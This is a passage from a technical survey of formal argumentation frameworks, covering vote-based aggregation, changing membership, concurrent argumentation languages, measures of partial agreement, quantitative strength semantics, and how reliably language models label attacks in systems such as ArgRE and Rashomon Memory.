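| The original three | 2–1 | {f} | {f} |
| One supporter of the attack leaves | 1–1 | {f} or {f, m} | {f} |
| Instead, a fourth villager joins and votes against it | 2–2 | {f} or {f, m} | {f} |
| A fifth joins and votes against it too | 2–3 | {f, m} | {f, m} |

The meadow is equally dry in every row. Anyone who wants the fair held there could win by bringing two friends to the meeting, without making a new argument.

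Voting can also produce a cycle that no member's graph contained. Suppose three members consider arguments x, y and z. The first thinks x attacks y and y attacks z, the second thinks y attacks z and z attacks x, and the third thinks z attacks x and x attacks y. Each member accepts two arguments, and each argument is accepted by two members. But each attack also has two votes, so the merged graph is a cycle of three. It has no stable extension, and under the other semantics the group accepts nothing.

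Coste-Marquis and colleagues mention that a group could consider only graphs without cycles, which have a single extension that is fast to compute. In this case, three such graphs are equally close to the group, and they are the members' own graphs, so the group still has no agreement.

Members who share one graph can instead vote on each argument's label. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) studies this approach. Majority votes can give an inconsistent result, however. Suppose there are two objections to a picnic, that it will rain and that the park will be shut. Each objection conflicts with a rival argument, that it will be dry or that the park will be open. One member accepts only the objection about rain, another accepts only the one about the park, and a third accepts neither. The group then rejects the picnic by two votes to one, even though it also rejects each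 objection by two votes to one.

### What happens to a departed member's arguments

A group must also decide whether to keep a member's arguments after the member leaves. In the method of Coste-Marquis and colleagues, the merged framework contains only arguments that a current agent holds. If Priya goes home before Quentin has adopted t, her argument about the water test, t disappears and Quentin rejects swimming again. Under this kind of rule, people can win a debate by staying longer than their opponents.

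If a participant leaves but its arguments stay, someone else may need to defend them. *Risk Agoras* (2013) sets out rules for debating the risks of a chemical. Anyone may take part at any time, and a participant who asserts a claim must provide an argument for it when challenged. If that participant leaves, nobody has this duty. The others could treat the claim as unsupported once someone challenges it, or let someone who believes it take over the duty.

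The same question arises for defence against attacks. *A Principle-based Analysis of Abstract Agent Argumentation Semantics* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies frameworks that record which agents hold each argument. Suppose the neighbour who vouched for the old tree has gone home, and someone objects that fungus is growing at its base. If agents may defend only arguments they hold themselves, another neighbour who knows that the fungus is harmless must adopt the absent neighbour's argument before defending it. Some semantics instead give preference to arguments held by more agents, so an argument can weaken when an agent who holds it leaves, even if nobody objects to it.

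*Minimal defence* describes a policy between using only one's own arguments and using another agent's just as freely. Suppose Denis wants to defend his arguments against Theo's attacks, and Olivia has arguments that could help. Under this policy, Denis uses Olivia's arguments only where his own fail. If Olivia leaves and her arguments go with her, he loses only arguments that he could never have defended alone. If he had used her arguments freely, he might also have to replace some of her replies with his own.

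### Arguing at the same time

Members of a group may also speak at once. Bistarelli and Taticchi's language for this situation, which they present in *A concurrent language for modelling agents arguing on a shared argumentation space*, gives all the agents access to one framework. An agent can:

- add arguments and attacks;
- remove them;
- check whether particular arguments and attacks are present;
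- test whether an argument has a given label, either in at least one labelling (credulously) or in all of them (sceptically).

Each check or test has a waiting version and a failing version. If the condition is not met, the waiting version pauses the agent until it is, while the failing version ends that line of the program. The language can also run agents in parallel, either by *maximum parallelism*, where they all act in the same step, or by *interleaving*, where they take turns in an order that the program does not fix.

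If one agent adds an argument while another removes it, and their actions are interleaved, the result depends on which action comes first. The argument ends up absent if the addition comes first, but present if the removal does, because there is nothing yet to remove.

The timing of a check can change a verdict as well. The following story has the structure of one of their examples. A scheduling program adds the arguments "charge the van now" and "charge the van tonight", then has two possible next moves:

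- If the argument "electricity is at its peak price" is present, record that it attacks "charge now".
- If "charge now" is accepted, remove "charge tonight".

The scheduler checks both conditions and picks at random among the moves whose condition holds. Meanwhile, a second program adds the argument about the price. If this argument arrives after the check, only the second move is available. The scheduler removes "charge tonight", nothing attacks "charge now", and the van charges at the peak price. If the argument arrives before the check, both moves are available. If the scheduler then records the attack, it rejects "charge now" and accepts "charge tonight".

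Both programs behave as written, and locks prevent them from changing the framework at the same time. This protects the data from corruption, but it does not ensure that the scheduler has received all the relevant information before it commits to a decision.

A designer can use waiting checks to control the order in which agents add arguments. In a debate in *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (2023), Bob and Carol wait for Alice's argument to appear, then add their replies together with attacks on it. Without a timeout, they would wait forever if Alice left before speaking. The timed version of the language has timeouts that end such a wait in failure. Bistarelli and Taticchi call their language very permissive because any agent can delete any other agent's arguments, and neither waiting checks nor timeouts restrict this.

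### Measuring partial agreement

Groups often act together without agreeing on everything. *Computing consensus* (2014) models deliberation as a series of steps, each adding one argument and the group's combined view of how it relates to the arguments already discussed. A partial agreement is *robust* if no further deliberation could undermine it. Because this standard is demanding, a group may settle for knowing how much of its agreement is at risk.

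Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, measure agreement on a chosen set of arguments, called the *topic*. The members share one graph but may reach different conclusions, because they use different semantics or because they rank the values behind the arguments differently. A member's satisfaction with a proposal is the proportion of topic arguments on which the proposal matches the member's own verdict. (A member with several extensions uses the closest one.)

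Suppose a library board is discussing three arguments, one each for Sunday opening, a café and longer evening hours. Ines accepts all three, Jonas accepts those for the café and the longer hours, and Kim accepts none.

| Proposal | Ines | Jonas | Kim | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café and evenings | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
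| Café only | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |

The group's degree of agreement is the best score any proposal can achieve. Here the *minimal* agreement is 1/3, and the *mean* and *median* agreement are both 2/3. The median can hide a serious disagreement, because adopting all three plans achieves the best median even though Kim opposes all of them.

### How much of an agreement survives

Whether an agreement lasts under normal expansion depends on which semantics the members use. *Weak cautious monotony* requires that if no new argument attacks an extension, some extension after the expansion still contains all of it. Grounded, complete and preferred semantics meet this requirement, but stable semantics can violate it when an added argument attacks itself.

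If all the members reason in this way and accept the whole topic, their agreement stays complete until a new argument attacks an extension they rely on, provided that the topic stays the same. Kampik and Nieves also limit how far minimal agreement can fall when members agree on only part of the topic. Let n be the number of topic arguments after the expansion, and k the number that all the members accepted before it. Their limit is

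1 − (⌊n/2⌋ + k)/n,

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. This promises too much. Suppose two travellers agree to leave at eight and to bring a map, and then hear the arguments from the river crossing: two conflicting reports both attack an old timetable, which attacks "take the tunnel". They add the tunnel to their topic, so n = 3, k = 2 and the formula allows no fall at all. But a traveller who uses preferred semantics accepts the tunnel and one who uses grounded semantics does not, so their agreement falls from 1 to 2/3. For two members, the principle does guarantee that the k shared arguments stay shared. A compromise can then split the rest, so agreement is at least (k + ⌊(n − k)/2⌋)/n, which is 2/3 here.

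*Strong relaxed monotony* makes it harder for members to abandon an agreement. They may drop an accepted set of arguments only if they come to accept an attacker whose defence does not depend on itself. Suppose a committee has agreed to hire a caterer, then hears one report that the caterer has gone out of business and another that it has doubled its prices. The reports attack each other, and both attack the choice of caterer. Under all of Dung's semantics, the committee would stop accepting the caterer. Under strong relaxed monotony, it keeps the agreement because each report's only defence against the other is its own attack.

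None of Dung's semantics satisfies this principle, so members would have to commit to it and adjust their conclusions. The agreement would last longer, but partly because the members had promised to disregard some objections. In the caterer's case both reports are bad news, and the committee would carry on without an answer to either.

Kampik and Nieves also ran experiments on random frameworks with three agents who ranked values differently. They started with one to ten arguments and added up to 15 more. Median agreement was the most stable measure and minimal agreement the least. Agreement changed more when new arguments joined the topic, but the number of added arguments had no clear effect. Both the experiments and the guarantees assume that membership stays the same, so they do not cover the newcomers at the village meeting.

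### Arguments with numerical strengths

So far, members have either accepted an argument or not. In a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, arguments can support as well as attack one another, and each has an initial strength, often between 0 and 1. A semantics calculates each argument's final strength from its initial strength and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, use a semantics called DFQuAD for their examples. Let τ be an argument's initial strength. For its attackers, subtract each one's strength from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1 to get the combined attack A. Do the same for the supporters to get the combined support S. The final strength is

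- τ + (1 − τ)(S − A) if the support is at least as strong as the attack;
- τ − τ(A − S) otherwise.

They study how such strengths change over a sequence of frameworks, relative to a threshold above which an argument counts as credible. Suppose neighbours are planning a street party and set the threshold at 0.5. The arguments for closing the street and for hiring a band both start at 0.6. Someone then adds a forecast of rain, which has strength 0.5 and attacks the argument for closing the street. Someone else replies that the forecast is for another town. This reply has strength 0.8 and reduces the forecast's strength to 0.1.

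| Stage | Close the street | Hire a band |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Forecast added | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Forecast answered | 0.54 | 0.60 |

An argument is *safe* if it is credible at every stage, and *live* if it is credible at the last stage. The argument for the band is safe and live. The argument for closing the street is live but not safe. It also *oscillates*, because it crosses the threshold.

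Fairness concerns whether the topic arguments do equally well. A topic is *ideally fair* if all its arguments are safe whenever one is safe, *live fair* if all are live whenever one is live, and *cautiously fair* if all are live whenever one is safe. The neighbours' topic is live fair and cautiously fair but not ideally fair. Ganguly and colleagues also define two numerical scores that compare how often each argument is credible. Here the counts are 2 and 3, which gives about 0.97 on a score based on entropy, where 1 means perfect equality.

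These measures assess fairness to arguments, not to the people who put them forward. A dialogue in which no argument is ever credible counts as ideally fair and gets an entropy score of 1. Liveness also depends on when the dialogue stops. If the neighbours had stopped after the forecast, closing the street would not have been live. A group that keeps arguing has no last stage to check.

Safety and liveness coincide under weak expansions because, under DFQuAD and similar semantics, the new arguments cannot affect the strengths of old ones. Guarantees for other changes are hard to find. Ganguly and colleagues give an example in which steadily strengthening one argument first raises another's final strength and then lowers it, so checking only the two extremes would not show what happens between them.

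### Explaining a change of mind

When a group's preferred option changes after members add several arguments, they may want to know which additions caused the change. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, search for sets of changed arguments that explain a shift in the relative strength of two options. In their main example, an agent stops preferring to sell a commodity and decides to buy it.

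The example fits the following story, with a simpler semantics that adds the strengths of supporters and subtracts those of attackers. Grain traders give buying an initial strength of 1 and selling 5. Argument a, that a drought is coming, has strength 1. It supports buying and attacks selling, so buying ends at 2 and selling at 4. Three changes follow:

- A second forecast raises the initial strength of a to 2.
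- The traders add d, that it has started to rain, with strength 1. It attacks a and supports e.
- They add e, that the road to the market will flood, with strength 3. It attacks selling.

Buying now has a strength of 2 and selling 0. To find the explanation, the traders apply the changes in every combination:

| Changes applied | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| a | 3 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 5 |
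| e | 2 | 1 |
| a and d | 2 | 4 |
| a and e | 3 | 0 |
| d and e | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

A *sufficient* explanation is a set of changes that ends selling's lead without the others. The change to a is sufficient because it produces a tie, and adding e is also sufficient. For a *counterfactual* explanation, undoing the changes while keeping everything else must also restore the old order. Adding e is the only single change that qualifies, because undoing the change to a leaves a tie. A *necessary* explanation is a set of changes, at least one of which must happen for selling to lose its lead. Here the set contains the change to a and the addition of e, since adding d alone leaves selling ahead.

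A trader who still wants to sell should therefore dispute the flooding of the road. Disputing the second drought forecast would at best make the two options equal. With three changes, the traders have only eight combinations to compare, but each further change doubles that number, so Kampik and colleagues provide heuristics that narrow the search.

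## How reliable are frameworks that language models build and rebuild?

A program can reliably compute which arguments to accept in a framework that a language model builds, but the framework itself may be wrong, and the model might build a different one the next time. Dung's theory takes attacks as given, so it does not specify which arguments a new argument attacks. If the arguments come from a knowledge base, its rules determine this. In an open-ended discussion, a person or a language model has to read the new argument and decide what it attacks.

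Systems built in 2025 and 2026 typically have agents write arguments in ordinary language. A model then labels the attacks between them, and a standard semantics determines which arguments to accept. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) adds a last stage, in which the program either turns the result into a decision or gives it to a model that decides.

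Suppose a passenger tells the driver, "My cousin crossed the bridge at nine." Whether this attacks the report that the bridge is closed depends on when the report came out and which day the passenger means. If the model wrongly leaves out the attack, the framework treats the two statements as compatible.

### Negotiating requirements with ArgRE

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, describe a system that negotiates the requirements for new software. Five agents run by a language model propose requirements, each from one point of view: safety, efficiency, energy use, security, or ethics and regulation. They then argue in pairs for up to three rounds. A model extracts proposals, critiques and refinements (revised proposals) from the record, and fixed rules draw the attacks:

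- A critique attacks the proposal it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the proposal it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique it answers.

A model also looks for conflicts between arguments from different negotiations. The system adds an attack if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.85.

In the main example, two agents discuss how quickly a self-driving car must combine the data from its sensors:

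| Argument | Agent | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a₁: allow 500 milliseconds, for thorough checks | Safety | none |
| a₂: the car's planning cycle allows only 30 | Efficiency | a₁ |
| a₃: use a fast check, plus a slow one for anomalies | Safety | a₁, a₂ |
| a₄: the slow check must run in the background, with a fallback | Efficiency | a₃ |
| a₅: use a fast check, a background check and a fallback | Safety | a₃, a₄ |
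| a₆: accept this design | Efficiency | a₂ |

Nothing attacks a₅ or a₆, so the system accepts both. Together they defeat a₂, a₃ and a₄. This leaves a₁ with no undefeated attacker, so the extension is {a₁, a₅, a₆}, which includes the 500-millisecond proposal that the safety agent had already replaced. Cheng and colleagues treat a₁ as a record of the original aim, and a later step merges it into a₅. The rules represent replacement as attack, so when a₅ replaces a₃, it also defends a₁, which a₃ had replaced. An extra attack from a₅ on a₁ would prevent this.

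The attack from a₆ on a₂ is the only one in the example that comes from a model's judgement instead of a rule. Without this attack, the extension would be {a₂, a₅, a₆}. Whether the system accepts the original proposal or the objection to it therefore depends on one label from the model.

Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects, with three runs each, using the model GPT-4o mini. They compared it with two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev, and with a version of ArgRE that merges requirements by priority instead of using formal argumentation:

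| Measure | MARE | iReDev | ArgRE without argumentation | ArgRE, grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory clauses covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Similarity in meaning to the first proposals | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Feasibility, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 | 4.60 |

Argumentation cannot explain ArgRE's lead over the earlier systems, because the version without argumentation did at least as well on every measure in the table. Argumentation may have reduced the coverage of regulations, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Cheng and colleagues explain that when ArgRE drops a replaced proposal, it can stop covering a clause that only that proposal satisfied.

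The claimed benefit of argumentation in ArgRE is better explanations. Three raters scored how well ArgRE and a version without argumentation justified 21 requirements. ArgRE averaged 4.32 out of 5, and the other version averaged 3.07. But the raters saw ArgRE's graph and a trace of each decision, while for the other version they saw only the final list of requirements, so the test compared an explanation with no explanation. The raters also agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). ArgRE could reconstruct a complete trace for only 41% of the requirements it accepted.

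None of the model's labels reached the 0.85 threshold in the main runs, so these results do not show how well a model labels attacks. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 in a separate test, the self-driving project gained 18 model-labelled attacks, compared with an average of 12 from its rules. The new attacks created cycles, and grounded and preferred semantics began to give different results.

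### Four questions, four graphs

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) relies on a language model for every attack. Its three agents received the same eight observations about a business client that had been given a 15% discount. The agents represented relationship strategy, risk management and financial planning, and each stored only what mattered to its own goals. For each question, every agent proposed an interpretation and could attack the others' proposals as misleading. The system then computed the grounded extension.

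The four questions produced four different graphs. Three agents can make six attacks on one another. The last column shows what happens if we change each attack in turn, removing it if present and adding it if absent.

| Question | Attacks | Accepted | Single changes that alter the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three | 6 of 6 |
| Should the client's subsidiary get similar terms? | 2 | risk, finance | 2 of 6 |
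| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk | 4 of 6 |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none | 0 of 6 |

A single labelling error would therefore overturn the agreement about the discount, but could not affect the deadlock over the review.

Sadowski and Chudziak see the differences between the graphs as sensitivity to context, and some of the attacks support this view. On the question about risk, for example, the risk agent objected that a fall in profit margins measures financial performance, not risk. The number of attacks should also vary with the material. In *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), a system that turns text into graphs found far fewer attacks in a risk assessment (a ratio of 1:12) than in a debate between Barack Obama and John McCain (1:4).

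But the results could also reflect instability. When describing their design, Sadowski and Chudziak say that the question "Was the Meridian renewal a success?", where Meridian is the client, should produce irreconcilable answers. Yet the similar question of whether the discount was a good decision produced no attacks. They don't claim that the system works better than simpler ones, and they describe the reliability of the attacks as an open question.

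One could separate the two explanations by asking each question many times, in different words and with the agents in a different order. If the graphs reflect context, they should vary much more between questions than between versions of the same question. Repeating the exact wording would not be enough. Sadowski and Chudziak set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0, but a model that gives the same answer to identical text could still answer a paraphrase differently. People would also have to judge whether the attacks are right, because a model can be consistently wrong.

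### How well models recognise attacks

In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), Bąba and Chudziak tested models on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. The models had to classify the first statement as supporting the second, attacking it, or doing neither. The F1 scores for attacks ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the proportion of reported attacks that are real with the proportion of real attacks that a model finds. The test set contained only 42 attacks, so a few answers could shift the scores considerably. The models were also from the Gemini 2.5 family, which newer models have since surpassed.

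Bąba and Chudziak also had two copies of a model argue for the two likeliest labels while a more capable model judged the debate. Debating every pair improved 249 labels and worsened 236. Debating only the 332 least certain pairs improved 84 and worsened 48. When the first answer already had high confidence, a debater could often mislead the judge with a plausible argument for the wrong label.

Models can also check graphs that another model has built. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), Bąba and Chudziak inserted errors into human-drawn graphs of 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash found nearly all of the errors, including 97% of the cycles among supporting arguments. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdicts on about 6% of the correct graphs varied across three runs on the same input.

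An ordinary program can find such structural errors in about a millisecond without false alarms. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running exact checks first, then using a solver to test whether the graph's main claim survives the attacks on it. A model would review only what these methods cannot check, such as whether the graph matches the text.

Different models also build different graphs of the same debate. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to score how strongly each argument in a debate attacked each of the others. A fixed formula then turned each model's scores into a ranking of the arguments. On average, two models' rankings put about 81% of pairs of arguments in the same order, compared with about 66% when the models ranked the arguments directly.

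This is a reason to ask a model many small questions and combine the answers with a formula. However, a Dung framework needs a yes-or-no decision on each attack. When Misra and colleagues kept only the attacks that scored above 0.6 in one debate, the six graphs differed visibly. Models can rank attacks in the same order of strength and still differ on which ones to include.

### Formal argumentation against free-form debate

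In free-form debate, models read one another's answers, criticise them and revise their own, without an argument graph or formal semantics. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that most let every model read all the others' messages in full and then took a vote. They warn against comparing results across studies, because each setup involves about a dozen design choices that authors often leave unstated.

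Free-form debate is a weak baseline on questions with known answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several studies in which debate did not consistently beat one well-prompted model or a vote among separate answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting accounts for most of the improvement credited to debate. For one small model, voting alone raised average accuracy from 72% to 77%.

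A formal system can be more accurate than debate. *MArgE* (2025) combines trees of arguments from several models and calculates the strength of the claim at the root. It was up to 8.4% more accurate than the best version of a debate baseline, but less accurate in two cases, by at most 2.6%.

Han and colleagues compared formal methods with simpler alternatives on 2,186 questions about real debates, such as which side won:

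| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, an earlier formal method | 65.7% |
| One model answering directly | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 76.4% |
| A specialised decision model answering directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, their own formal method | 78.4% |

ArgLLM has a model invent arguments for and against an answer, then calculates the answer's strength. This was less accurate than asking the model directly. Qnt-Arg bases its arguments on what the speakers said and uses the decision model's direct answer as the initial strength. With a neutral initial strength, its accuracy fell to 74.8%. Much of its advantage therefore came from the direct answer, which the decision model gave without any argumentation.

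The formal calculation still seems to have helped. A language model reached only 75.1% when Han and colleagues gave it the same arguments, attacks and initial answer and let it decide. But when the decision model was at least 80% confident, the calculation introduced 33 errors and corrected only 25 of the model's own.

They also tested formal methods on checking facts against retrieved documents. ArgRAG, an earlier method, was less accurate than a model that only read the documents, by 3 to 16 percentage points across six settings. Their own method, Qlt-Arg, has the more credible of two conflicting passages attack the other, then gives a model a list of the passages in the grounded extension. One question was whether a hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it said that vomiting had caused a tear. The model answered wrongly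 from the passages alone, and correctly when it also had their credibility scores and the list.

With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so in those cases it could not help the model choose between them.

### Redrawing the graph after a change

A model that labels attacks inconsistently can also change the attacks between old arguments when a framework is rebuilt. Suppose a group has 20 arguments and someone adds another. If the program rebuilds the whole graph, the model has to judge 420 ordered pairs, and 380 of these involve only old arguments. If it changes its answer for 1% of the old pairs, about four attacks will appear or disappear although nobody has said anything about them. The change is then not a normal expansion, so the guarantees about which old extensions survive no longer apply.

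The program can avoid this by asking only about the 40 pairs that include the new argument. But it then keeps any old mistakes and may miss a real change in an old attack, as when the new statute reversed the attack in the tenant's dispute.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, also limit what a model can change at once. Each agent stores its assumptions, evidence and claims as separate items with numerical strengths. It revises them through *patches*, which add or update particular items, instead of rewriting all its beliefs. After each patch, a program ensures that no claim is stronger than the weakest item it depends on. Patching follows the AGM idea of minimal change, but the model still chooses which items to patch and how strong to make them.

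People can also correct the graph directly. In ArgRE, an engineer who thinks an attack is mistaken can delete it, and the system recomputes the accepted requirements in under a second without repeating the negotiation. ArgRE uses a confidence threshold to decide which attacks to include, so it ignores an attack with a confidence of 0.84 and treats one with 0.86 as definite. To find the attacks most worth checking, it could instead treat attacks with middling confidence as uncertain and test whether the conclusion is stable.
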